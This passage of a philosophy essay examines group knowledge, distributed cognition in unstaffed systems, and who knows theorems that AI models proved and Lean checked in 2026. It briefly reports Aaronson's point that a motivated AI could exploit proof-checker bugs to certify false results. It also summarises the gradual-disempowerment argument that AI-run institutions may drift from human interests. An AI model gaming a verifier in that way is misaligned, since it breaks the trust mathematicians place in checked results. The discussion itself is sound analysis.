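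Ludwig claims only that examples like these don't establish that group minds exist, not that group minds are impossible. His argument counts against Hutchins's remark that the *Palau*'s organisation discovered its new division of labour. For Ludwig, a system solves a problem only if it represents the problem as its own and intentionally works on it, and nobody aboard had set out to design a division of labour.

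Ludwig's analysis fits "prove" better than "know", however. Proving is something people do, and each person can do part of it. "We know *q*" usually means that each of us knows *q*, which is false here. On his approach, the full description of publication day is that two people each know half of an argument and a journal contains the whole. That description leaves open whether this amounts to knowledge.

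Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, distinguishes three grades of social knowledge:

- Socially facilitated knowledge belongs to an individual who had help, such as a scientist who trusts a colleague's calibration reading.
- Socially extended knowledge also belongs to an individual, but one who has worked so closely with a colleague that the colleague's information processing has become part of their own way of finding things out.
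- Distributed knowledge belongs to the group itself, and perhaps to none of its members.

Only distributed knowledge requires a group that can hold beliefs in its own right, so Pritchard's use of "distributed" is much narrower than Hutchins's. Pritchard argues that anyone who claims to find distributed knowledge in science must first show that the two weaker kinds can't account for the case. He doubts that even the huge physics experiments studied by the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina meet this test. In support, he cites the philosopher K. Brad Wray's observation that when a member of a research team turns out to have falsified evidence, the others hold that person responsible, not the team. This is fairly weak evidence, because colleagues with reputations to protect have a reason to blame the individual.

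If the assistant told the physicist that the mathematician's half had arrived and the paper was out, the physicist would know *q* with help from others. Real collaborations are nearly always like this, since authors normally read the paper before it appears. In the strict version nobody believes *q*, so neither of the weaker kinds applies, and either the team knows *q* or nobody does yet. Pritchard gives good reason to think such cases are rare, but their rarity doesn't settle whether the team knows *q* when one occurs.

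The philosopher Søren Harnow Klausen would judge groups and individuals by the same standard, and points out that we normally require little of individuals before saying they know something. A commuter knows the way to work without thinking about it or being able to justify each turning. If that is enough for a person, it seems unfair to demand conscious belief and explicit reasons from a team. By this modest standard, the proof team has a reasonable claim to know *q*. But the comparison also raises a doubt, because the commuter can use what they know whenever they set out, while the team can't use *q* until somebody opens the journal or puts the halves together.

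### The forgotten paper

Bird also makes a bolder claim, about whole scientific communities. In his example, Dr N makes a discovery in a field that attracts little interest, and a journal publishes it after the usual peer review. Years later, Dr N is dead, and the editor, the referees and the few readers have all died or forgotten the paper. Later still, Professor O needs results from that field, searches the indexes, finds the paper and cites it. Bird holds that science knew the result all along, even when no living person had it in mind.

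Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, pairs this case with Bird's case of Dr Q, a recluse who makes a discovery and dies with the results hidden away. If Bird is right that Dr Q knew something science didn't, and that in the earlier case science knew something nobody alive did, then what a community knows is largely independent of what its members know.

Bird gives three conditions for a community that can know things in this way. It must produce statements, which in science are mostly published papers. It must have mechanisms, such as peer review, that make those statements more likely to be true. And the statements must feed into what the community does or investigates next. In Lackey's reconstruction, which Povich accepts, such a community knows a proposition when that proposition is true and accessible to the members who need it.

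These conditions concern what knowledge does for a community, not what goes on in anyone's head. Bird (2014), in *When is There a Group that Knows?*, combines distributed cognition with the sociology of Émile Durkheim, who thought that the division of labour binds people by making them depend on one another. Bird's main example is the community of semiconductor physicists. Pharr (2025), in *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?*, suggests that some groups of specialist philosophers ought to meet Bird's conditions but apparently don't yet.

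Kallestrup accepts that the proof team knows *q* but rejects the claim about Dr N. In his view, a scientific community lacks the kind of shared plan or goal that a research team has, so it isn't the right sort of group to know anything as a whole.

Lackey's first objection is that it is reasonable to act on what one knows, and a group can act only through its members. Suppose Dr N's result bears on whether a drug is safe. If a committee approved the drug while the result was forgotten, it would be right only by luck, because none of its members had heard of the result. Lackey concludes that the community didn't know the result, because it couldn't reasonably act on it.

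Povich replies that Lackey confuses acting *on* knowledge with merely acting *in accordance with* it. Someone may know that a bridge is closed but take another road because it is prettier. Their choice accords with what they know but isn't based on it, which doesn't show that they were ignorant. The community would act on Dr N's result only if the paper itself influenced the decision. Povich imagines an automated system that screens old papers for statistical strength and passes the strong ones to a second system, which the community trusts. The second system recommends developing a drug, and somebody clicks "approve" without learning of Dr N's result.

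The example makes it plausible that an unread paper could guide a reasonable decision. The example is less relevant to Dr N's own community, which had no such system. The paper guided no decisions there from the time everyone forgot it until Professor O's search.

Hiller and Randall answer a similar objection about a population commission with 47 members. Each member enters data separately, and a computer works out that births in one part of the population are rising. Lackey points out that if the members had to vote on more funding for that part, they would have no reason to vote for it. Hiller and Randall reply that the commission could have voted beforehand to raise funding if the computer found an increase, and left an intern to press the button. A group acts on its knowledge through its own procedures, and polling the members may not be one of them. This seems right, but it works only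 for decisions that somebody foresaw, and Hiller and Randall accept that groups are less flexible than people.

Lackey's second objection concerns counter-evidence. If nearly all scientists came to believe the opposite of Dr N's result, taught it, and approved drugs that depend on it, it would be strange to say that the community still knew the result. But if the scientists' belief cancels the community's knowledge, then members' beliefs can destroy social knowledge even though it didn't need their beliefs to exist. Lackey finds this arbitrary. Letting belief cancel knowledge would also make social knowledge rarer than Bird would like, because scientists disagree about so much.

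According to Povich, the paper could instead undermine the popular belief, because it is true, comes from a reliable process and is easy to find. A community looks up old results the way a person searches their memory. If there are also misleading papers that support the popular belief, Povich allows that they and the true paper may cancel each other out.

The comparison with memory doesn't show that the scientific community knows what is in Dr N's paper. A person might note in their diary that a shop shuts at five, forget the note, and tell everybody that the shop shuts at six. They should have checked the diary, but they don't know that the shop shuts at five. Otto's notebook is different, because Otto regularly consults it. Like the forgotten diary note, Dr N's paper is something the scientists should have looked up, but its existence gives little reason to credit their community with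 knowledge.

### Accessible to whom?

Lackey compares the forgotten paper to an unopened letter in which a friend confesses to a crime. The person with the letter on their desk could easily find out about the crime but doesn't yet know. Povich thinks this assumes what Lackey needs to prove, and that the paper is more like a memory nobody has called up. Dr N's paper is closer to the memory, since the referees and a few others once read it, but a result that no one has ever read is closer to the letter.

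That difference matters if we change the proof case so that nobody reads the output. The physicist and the mathematician send off their halves, the assistant publishes the paper, and no one opens it. The paper cannot have had ordinary peer review, because a referee would have read *q*. The only checks are those each researcher made on their own half, so Bird's requirement of a mechanism that promotes truth is harder to meet. The table shows how five of the accounts apply to this case at three stages. Most of the verdicts are inferences from what the philosophers wrote about other examples.

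| Account | Unread, researchers alive | Unread, researchers dead, paper in the index | Paper survives, but nobody can find or follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lackey | No, only in a position to know | No | No |
| Ludwig | No reason to think that a group knows | The same | The same |
| Kallestrup | Yes, the team knows | No | No |
| Hiller and Randall | Yes, if the arrangement worked as planned | Possibly, if scientists routinely search old papers | No |
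| Bird | Yes | Yes, if the checks on it were good enough | No |

Even on Bird's account, there is no knowledge in the last column, because the paper is no longer accessible. Povich explains that "accessible" means accessible to other scientists, not necessarily to the public, so access depends on readers with particular training. Professor O had to suspect that such a result existed, search under the index's terms, follow the argument and judge whether to trust it, and the library supplied none of these abilities.

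A group also doesn't know something merely because a competent person could look it up. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers could have read the ship's true position from their second receiver at any time, so if accessible information were enough, the bridge crew would have known where the ship was until it ran aground. Hiller and Randall avoid this conclusion by requiring that the group's way of using information works, which it didn't on that bridge. Bird takes a similar view near the end of his original 2010 article, where he writes that the essential thing is the knowledge's capacity "to play a social role", and that accessibility is only the usual means to it.

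Kallestrup objects to Bird that if the library burned down, the community's supposed knowledge would vanish without any change in its members. Suppose instead that the library survives, but the last people who can follow the mathematics in the crystal paper retire without training successors. The paper is still on the shelf and in the index, but a student who found it could do nothing with it. Bird's community can know a result that nobody has in mind, but only if someone, or perhaps something, could make use of it.

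## Does distributed cognition still apply when no humans are left?

If nobody can follow the crystal paper any more, a machine might still be able to. A system of only libraries, instruments and computers could then keep using what people had found out. It is less clear whether distributed cognition theory could describe such a system or applies only to systems that include people.

The basic terms of distributed cognition don't require humans. Under parity, a researcher describes people and artifacts in the same terms when they do the same job. Halverson, a former student of Hutchins, writes in *Activity Theory and Distributed Cognition* (2002) that the theory focuses on the sociotechnical system, which "usually (but not necessarily) includes individuals."

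Halverson's example is a telephone hotline for personnel questions at a large company. In the simplest kind of call, a mortgage lender might want to check that somebody works there. The agent, Joan, types the person's name and social security number into a call record on her own computer. The staff database is on a separate terminal about three metres away, because the two systems are incompatible. So Joan copies the number onto paper, disconnects her headset, walks over and looks it up. Halverson traces these steps much as Hutchins traced a bearing, and counts Joan, her mouse and the telephone all as agents.

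Now suppose the company connects the two computers, and the lender's computer sends its request directly. Joan, the paper and the walk drop out, but a researcher can still trace the number from the request to the database. Halverson wrote that with more automation the same call might involve one person "or even none", although she found it hard to imagine a complicated call about insurance payments without a person.

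The method of tracing representational states therefore still works when a system has no people in it. This is a modest result, because an engineer could trace the number equally well without mentioning cognition. It is harder to say whether an unstaffed system thinks or knows anything, and Hutchins's book gives some support to both answers.

### The missing person in classical AI

According to UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, a summary that Hutchins wrote for students, he argues in the book's last chapter that cognitive scientists made a serious mistake by assuming that the people in a sociocultural system have the same cognitive properties as the system.

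Written arithmetic shows how this could happen. Few people can multiply 456 by 789 in their heads, but many can do it on paper. Giere's *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition* lists what the person contributes: writing the figures in the right places, handling them in the right order, and remembering the products of single digits. The person and the paper together produce the answer, 359,784.

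Engineers later built computers that could do the whole job alone. Researchers in classical AI then proposed that the mind also works by applying formal rules to symbols stored inside it. Hutchins objects that they had moved the symbols from paper into the head. On page 363, in a passage Halverson quotes, he says their model describes "a sociocultural system from which the human actor has been removed."

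He meant the comparison literally. Colleagues had asked whether he was only speaking metaphorically when he described groups and their tools in mental terms. Vaesen quotes his answer in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*: "It's not a metaphorical extension at all."

On one reading, this suggests that distributed cognition still applies to an unstaffed system. If the computation always belonged to the person and the paper together, a machine that does all of it has taken over a process that was never just in someone's head. But Hutchins also complained that the classical, formal model leaves out some of what the person doing the sum has to do, such as seeing which column comes next and noticing when a smudged 3 might be an 8.

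On the *Palau*, people did a lot of this unglamorous work. Hutchins describes them as "glue" that holds the hardware together and as an adaptable "coordinating tissue". In his review of the book, Bruno Latour calls such metaphors weak and spongy, and thinks Hutchins should have specified the different ways in which people coordinate things. The criticism matters here because nobody can tell whether a machine could replace these people without knowing what they do to coordinate things.

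Hutchins's argument was also aimed at classical programs, which followed explicit rules. Language models learn patterns from examples, so his objection doesn't automatically apply to them. Paris IAS's *Distributed cognition and cognitive ethnography meet generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes his proposal to model a person's internal processing on the architecture of generative AI. This is only a plan for a month's residency, but it suggests that he regards the newer systems as a better model of the part that classical AI left out.

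### The missing bodies

Hutchins later wrote in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* that his own *Cognition in the Wild* said almost nothing about the navigators as "flesh-and-blood people", and that the whole approach had remained "oddly disembodied".

One of his examples comes from a molecular biology laboratory that his student Amaya Becvar studied. The head of the laboratory was explaining how a molecule called thrombin might change shape when another molecule attaches to it. She laid her hand on a diagram of thrombin, lifted it, and said that the molecule moves "either like this or like this." The first time, her fingertips closed like the mouth of a purse. The second time, her fingers turned around an imaginary axis through her palm. Her words didn't distinguish the two theories, and the diagram didn't move, so only her hand represented the difference.

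Hutchins regards such gestures as part of the thinking, not just as signs of it. If he is right, a researcher who traced only words and diagrams would miss some of the representational states in a laboratory. But the example doesn't show that the job needs a body, because a computer could simulate both movements without a hand. The biologist used her hand because it was a convenient way for a person to imagine a moving molecule and show it to others.

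Still, Hutchins's interests have moved towards people. The abstract of *Enaction, imagination, and insight* describes cognitive science as moving towards a view of cognition as "a biological phenomenon rather than a logical process", and his 2013 article is about the cultural surroundings of human cognition. One can apply the theory's general vocabulary to an unstaffed system, but much of the later research is about things such a system lacks.

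### The experiment as knower

The argument about whether such systems know anything began with systems that involved many people. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), Karin Knorr Cetina studied experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that each took several years and several hundred people. Giere quotes her conclusion that because no individual or small group could produce such results, the capacity to produce knowledge has shifted to the experiment itself. The physicists' conventions for naming experiments and listing authors reflect this. In the molecular biology laboratories she also studied, the individual scientist was still the knower.

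Knorr Cetina finds "a sort of consciousness" in the experiments. She means the constant reports and stories through which the physicists keep one another informed about the equipment and what needs doing next. The knower she describes consists largely of people talking, so it is not a good precedent for a laboratory without people, although AI agents that exchange reports might do something similar.

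Giere agrees with her that distributed systems of people and machines produce the knowledge in particle physics, but he sees no need for a special subject that has this knowledge. In his view, we can say "It has been scientifically established that *p*," and individuals can come to know *p* afterwards in the ordinary way. In *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2004), he likewise restricts agency to the human parts of these systems.

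Giere writes that perhaps we can agree that all currently existing cognitive systems have "a human somewhere in the system." This claim covers only the systems of his time and leaves open whether a cognitive system could exist without people. He adds that scientists are free to extend the concept of cognition to places where there are no minds. For Giere, an unstaffed system could therefore be cognitive, but it couldn't know anything.

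Deciding whether a system has no human in it is harder than it seems, because it depends on what counts as part of the system. Giere once observed a cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, at Indiana University that ran on electricity from coal mined in the western United States. He excludes the mines from the system because the coal makes results possible without affecting what they are. He would include a computer in Montana if it processed the data.

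By this rule, an electrician who only keeps the power on isn't part of the cognitive system, so a laboratory could have many staff but no people in its cognitive system. But a programmer who decided years ago how strong a signal must be to count as a particle still affects every result. Giere is inclined to include anything that contributes to the specific quality of the output, which would seem to include the programmer, so whether a system has people in it depends on how far back in time one looks.

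### Four functions of a telescope

Vaesen thinks that Giere can't reserve knowledge for people and still call the cognition distributed. His example is the Hubble Space Telescope, which Giere treats as a distributed cognitive system. Suppose that the overall function of the telescope and its scientists is to produce knowledge. Vaesen divides this into four smaller functions:

capture data → send them to Earth → put them into a form people can read → convert them into knowledge.

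In a genuinely distributed system, each part does something different from the whole. The parts of a watch don't keep time individually, but they enable the watch to keep time. If only people can have knowledge, however, the last function has to happen inside a scientist. Vaesen argues that this step is then the same as the overall function, the production of knowledge, so the other three are no longer parts of it. They belong to a separate system that produces data:

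(telescope: capture → send → put into readable form) → (scientist: convert into knowledge).

This is the traditional picture that Giere wanted to replace, in which instruments supply evidence and an individual mind has the knowledge. On that picture, even if the telescope did all the calculations and wrote an excellent report on the age of the universe, there would be no knowledge until a scientist endorsed the report.

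Giere might reply that people and machines *produce* the knowledge together, although only people *have* it. Vaesen answers that if a person's interpretation and endorsement are what turn data into knowledge, the person produces it. The scientist's dependence on the telescope doesn't show that they produce it jointly, since we also depend on the sun to see, and nobody counts the sun as part of our cognitive system.

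The weak point in Vaesen's argument is the claim that the last step is the same as the whole process. Both produce knowledge, but the scientist starts from data, while the whole system starts from starlight. Similarly, an oven that turns dough into bread does only part of the work of a bakery that starts with flour.

Vaesen's second argument is harder to answer. He says he needs to show only that the two-system picture explains the case equally well, because we should then keep the more conservative theory. This seems right as long as information flows only from the telescope to the scientist. But soon after Hubble's launch in 1990, astronomers recognised from its blurred images that the main mirror had the wrong shape. They worked out the error, and in 1993 astronauts fitted optics to correct it. The scientists' interpretation of the data changed how the telescope captured later data. We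 can still describe the scientists and the telescope as two systems that affect each other, but treating them as one makes it easier to explain how the error came to light.

Vaesen sees three ways out of the difficulty:

- We could apply parity to knowledge as well, and accept that artifacts can produce scientific knowledge. Vaesen notes in brackets that this would mean "in principle: no humans needed".
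- We could redefine scientific knowledge, for instance as nothing more than data.
- We could keep the traditional, individual account for now, and try to find out whether the distributed one explains more.

Vaesen recommended the last of these because he knew of no evidence that the distributed account did better. Osbeck and Nersessian had used its methods in biomedical engineering laboratories, but this showed only that the methods could be applied to science, not that they were an improvement.

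### A supernova with nobody watching

Since then, astronomers have built systems that partly perform the fourth function. In October 2023, Northwestern University announced that an automated system had found and classified a supernova, an exploding star, without human help. A program called BTSbot picked out the candidate in images from a sky survey in California and had another telescope measure its spectrum. A second program used the spectrum to identify the type of supernova, and the system reported the result to other astronomers.

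On Giere's view, the system produced a result, but there was no knowledge until somebody read the report. Lackey says much the same of Bird's forgotten paper. If we extend parity to knowledge, the system knew about the supernova before anyone read the report. It used a second measurement to check the first, so it had some grounds for its conclusion and did more than hold the information. But people had trained the software on more than a million earlier images, and astronomers had already decided which features of a spectrum distinguish one type from another. If we count everyone who shaped the output, Giere's remark about a human somewhere in the system still held.

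A sceptic can accept the example without taking Vaesen's first way out, by calling the report reliable data and saying that knowledge began with its first reader. This seems a bit strained if other telescopes have already responded to the report, since the reader then adds little except awareness. But anyone who thinks knowledge requires awareness will say that the reader supplied the missing element.

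### Which claims survive

Distributed cognition combines several claims, and some depend on people more than others. Blomberg distinguishes four, and the table uses his names for them. The last column applies each claim to a system with no people in it.

| Claim | What it says | Without people |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnography | Cognitive scientists have a poor idea of what minds do, and observing everyday work can improve it | One can still observe the system, but this reveals little about human minds |
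| Computation | Sociotechnical systems create, transform and pass on representational states, and cognitive science should study them | The description survives, but the reason for cognitive scientists to study such systems needs a new defence |
| Extended | An individual's cognitive processes can include things outside the body | There is no human individual to extend, although a robot might take that place |
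| Agency | A system can itself be an agent that remembers, perceives and reasons | It has to carry most of the argument |

Blomberg regards computation as the core of the theory, and its descriptive half holds up best without humans. But he argues that treating whole sociotechnical systems as cognitive is justified only if they are agents of some kind. This is the most controversial of the four claims, even for a ship with a full crew.

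He tentatively suggests that a system might be an agent if it computes with representations that play a role in the system but aren't representations for any of its members. For example, a telephone switch may keep waiting calls in an order that none of the people answering them has in mind. This condition is hard for a navigation team to meet, because somebody on the team usually understands each number.

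The condition is far too easy to meet in an unstaffed system. There are no human members, so none of the representations belongs to one, and even the controller of an ordinary lift would qualify. This isn't a mistake on Blomberg's part, because he proposed the idea for systems that include people. But removing all the people from a system isn't enough to make it an agent.

Something else would have to distinguish an agent from a lift, perhaps the way living organisms continually rebuild their own parts and boundaries. Blomberg suspects this is one reason many people refuse to think of sociotechnical systems as agents, and he thinks the idea of self-rebuilding applies to such systems only metaphorically. A ship's crew at least trains its own replacements, whereas most automated systems rely on outsiders for repairs.

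### Computation without cognition?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accept that systems like the *Palau*'s bridge compute but deny that they think. Blomberg reports that they regard Hutchins's theory as a theory of "naturally occurring computation". In their view, cognition requires representations whose meaning doesn't come from somebody else's conventions. A symbol on a chart means a lighthouse because mapmakers agreed that it should, but a sailor's thought about the lighthouse doesn't depend on any such agreement.

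By this standard, an autopilot that steers by stored coordinates doesn't think, because engineers decided what its numbers stand for. But Adams and Aizawa say only that cognition happens in brains "as a matter of contingent empirical fact". They leave open the possibility that a machine could think if its internal states acquired meaning through its own interactions with the world. Whether learning from large amounts of text or images would be enough is also disputed.

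The philosopher Robert Rupert asks what anyone gains by calling the larger system cognitive. He thinks we can explain the same observations by saying that thinking happens in people's heads and depends heavily on their tools and surroundings. On a staffed bridge, this explanation is nearly always available. Shalizi similarly describes the chart as an external representation for the quartermaster, not an internal one for the ship.

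An uncrewed ship has no quartermaster to read the chart, so if the position in its computer is a representation for anything, it is one for the ship's own steering. We also can't place the thinking in the crew's heads, which was the easiest rival explanation. This doesn't make the ship cognitive, because Rupert can still say that it merely computes. Shalizi also thinks that we need to speak of a system's own representations only when we can't assign them to particular components. A position stored in one autopilot would fail that test, but a pattern spread across many agents might pass it.

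Much of the theory's practical value doesn't depend on how this argument is resolved. An investigator needs to follow the representational states to discover that the *Royal Majesty*'s radar map and paper chart drew on the same receiver, but doesn't need to decide whether the bridge was thinking. Giere would settle the matter by treating "cognition" as a technical term that specialists may define as they like. Blomberg doesn't object in principle, but notes the complaint that this is redundant because social scientists already have ways to study organisations. For a system without people, engineers would make the complaint instead, because they have their own ways to study computers.

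### Whose goal is it?

Researchers in activity theory, an approach to studying work that grew out of Soviet psychology, raise a different objection, that distributed cognition puts people and things on the same level and so ignores motives, emotions and consciousness. They begin instead with a person who acts from some motive and uses tools to achieve an objective.

Halverson replies that researchers leave out emotion only as long as it stays inside someone's head. If Joan's irritation with a caller affects how she handles the call, it can be part of the analysis. Halverson adds that activity theory has its own problem with automation, because an automated task is difficult to analyse from the point of view of a person who isn't there.

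This reply deals better with emotion than with motive. We can describe a system as solving a problem only if we know its goal. Blomberg cites two activity theorists, Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, who argue that distributed cognition therefore suits highly structured systems with one overall goal. The *Palau*'s team had such a goal, to get the ship safely into port, and the pencil lines could be right or wrong only in relation to it.

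Hollan and Hutchins answer that goals can belong to institutions and need not belong to individuals. A hotline may have the goals of answering lenders and protecting employees' privacy, even if Joan cares about neither and works only for the pay. The company can write these goals into its rules and later into a program, and in that sense they can remain after everyone who answered the telephone has left.

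But an institution's stated goal may differ from the one it pursues. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore put pressure on an institution by withdrawing their labour, money or cooperation, as well as by voting or going to court. If AI takes over the work, institutions have less reason to respond to this pressure. Their goals could drift away from what people want even if nobody chooses this and every machine does its assigned job well.

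The argument is a forecast about whole societies, not a finding. Being needed has never guaranteed people good treatment, since slave owners needed slaves. Institutions also look after many people whose work they don't need, such as children and pensioners, though those people often have relatives who work and vote. Laws and owners could still direct an institution that has few staff. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that laws and ownership also depend on institutions that have, until now, needed people.

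The argument shows a limit of parity for distributed cognition. An analysis of the hotline treats Joan as a node that moves a number from a caller to a database, and a program can do that job faster. But Joan could also refuse to answer a caller. Suppose a man rings to find out whether his former wife still works at the company. Joan may realise that he isn't a lender and end the call, whether or not the rules mention such a case. She may also tell her colleagues, who would not want strangers to learn where they work, and they may press the company to change the rules.

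The company could give the program a stricter check than Joan's, which might well make it harder to fool. But the program has no job at the company and no former husband. If the managers later relaxed the check because lenders found it slow, no one at the hotline would be there to object, and a diagram of the system would still show a number going in and an answer coming out.

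## Who knows a theorem that a machine has proved?

The automated system that classified a supernova in 2023 could have been wrong, which gives a sceptic one reason to deny that it knew anything. Most of that doubt disappears in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof step by step even if nobody understands it. In the autumn of 2026, AI models solved or partly solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and people have understood only some of the proofs.

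### What a proof checker settles

Most of the checking uses Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof as code. A fairly small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

Human readers are less strict. Lance Fortnow, who studies the theory of computation, gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). One well-known proof needs the quantity

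n^k / 2^n

to be less than 1, where *n* is the length of the input and *k* is a fixed number. If *k* is 2, this fails for inputs of length 2, 3 and 4. On paper nobody worries about such short inputs, but a proof in Lean has to deal with them separately.

Lean can't check whether the statement in the code is the theorem its author meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs the Xena project to teach others Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example in the project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for any natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

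That mistake would do little harm, because the kernel should reject any supposed proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. Suppose somebody tries to fix the statement by requiring *a* to be greater than 0, but types *a* < 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement now covers no cases. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, and the file would still have "Fermat's Last Theorem" at the top.

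Anyone who knows Lean and some mathematics would spot this slip, but slips are harder to spot when the statement depends on long definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. In one AI-written version, the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it, presumably because a slip in a definition would probably have made the theorem false.

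Somebody also has to run the code. In 2026 an Anthropic model wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to run it. He wouldn't vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a 96-core machine. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the code follows a 1995 account of the proof by human mathematicians, so in this case people understood the argument before the machine formalized it.

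The kernel can have bugs too. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that past bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. But by 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

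### Who has read the 722 manuscripts?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did.

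Other papers in the release also depend on one another, so a single mistake can spread. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions rests on two other new results in the release. The paper adds that 14 more papers had needed repairs by 10 October, which it describes as normal for new mathematics.

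Even the papers with code vary in how much Lean has checked. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper solves an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. In mid-November, people had still not systematically compared the rest of the code with the papers, although Buzzard had no reason to expect mismatches.

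Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the 722 a person has read closely. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood just about any of the proofs. The known readers are mostly specialists who went straight to the problem they had worked on. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had spent much of her career working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is very hard to find even a slightly better approximate answer than current methods give.

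Moshkovitz started on the new proof that night and found it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help." It cited earlier work without explaining why the methods would apply despite results that seemed to rule them out. When she asked another AI model for the main claims about one part of the construction, the model had to gather them from all over the paper. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University, who describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin.

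Of the five abilities, the release mainly shows the ability to act correctly, which for a theorem means asserting something true that others can rely on. The withdrawals show that someone or something was also catching errors, though Lean could not have caught those errors because there was no code to check. The papers contain grounds, but few people could yet use those grounds to answer a question about the proof.

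Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objects that OpenAI revealed almost nothing about how it produced the results. This omission matters less for judging the theorems than for judging the model, because a reader can check a proof without knowing how it was found.

### From least to best understood

The **Riemann hypothesis** concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. One can estimate the number of primes up to a given number by treating each number *x* as prime with probability 1/ln *x*. Up to a million, this gives about 78,630, and the true count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the gap between the estimate and the true count never grows much faster than the square root of the given number, which for a million is 1,000.

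On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic models to prove a generalised form of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish the proof, and would probably still not understand it. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will need years to explain the ideas to themselves.

Mathematicians can already use the theorem, because results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold unconditionally. So they can act correctly on it. The proof is complete, but no person can survey it, and nobody can yet teach a student how it works.

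People have examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof more closely. It establishes that a quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also found that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on.

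Lean would accept the proof with or without the credits. But readers use credits to learn where an idea came from and who might be able to explain it, so omitting them makes it harder to give grounds and to train successors. The committee caught the omission, which a proof checker isn't designed to look for, only because some people still knew the earlier work.

The **Exponential Time Hypothesis** has spread further. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which one has to set *n* true-or-false switches so that a list of conditions, each involving three switches, all hold. There are 2ⁿ possible settings. The hypothesis said that no method could reduce the exponent below some fixed fraction of *n*. OpenAI and Anthropic each posted a refutation in late October. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's method as roughly

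n × log log n / √(log n),

up to a constant factor. As *n* grows, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, but it does so extremely slowly. If we ignore the constant and take logarithms to base 2, it reaches half of *n* only when *n* is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Nobody will use this method to solve real puzzles faster, so most of its value lies in what people can learn from it.

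They began learning from it almost at once. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that gave up some speed for simplicity, and Fortnow was recommending O'Donnell's as the place to start. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999, were among the people OpenAI recruited to verify and study its proof. In late November, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a still simpler proof. By then, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026) had outlined the argument on a blog that also covers philosophy and origami.

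All five abilities appear here, though AI may have helped with some of the later work. Several people can explain the grounds, and separate proofs from two companies give some protection against an error in either. Theorists also adapted to losing an assumption they had used to argue that many other problems are hard. Fortnow points out that these problems may still be hard, and that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many switches. A theorist needs to understand the method to see where it stops working, and successors are already learning it from accounts by O'Donnell and others.

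The **Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture** concerns what a quantum computer can do with random data. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question about a string of bits, each 0 or 1. The probability that it says yes depends on the string, and PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a formula of the relevant kind with only four bits:

probability of yes = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

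Changing the fourth bit moves the probability by 0.5, while changing any other bit moves it by at most 0.2. An ordinary computer that reads only the fourth bit can therefore determine whether the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.9. The conjecture is, roughly, that if the probability varies appreciably, some bit always has a fairly large influence, however long the string. An ordinary computer can read that bit, find the next influential one, and continue until the probability is nearly settled. For most random strings, it needs to read more bits than the quantum computer does, but not exponentially more.

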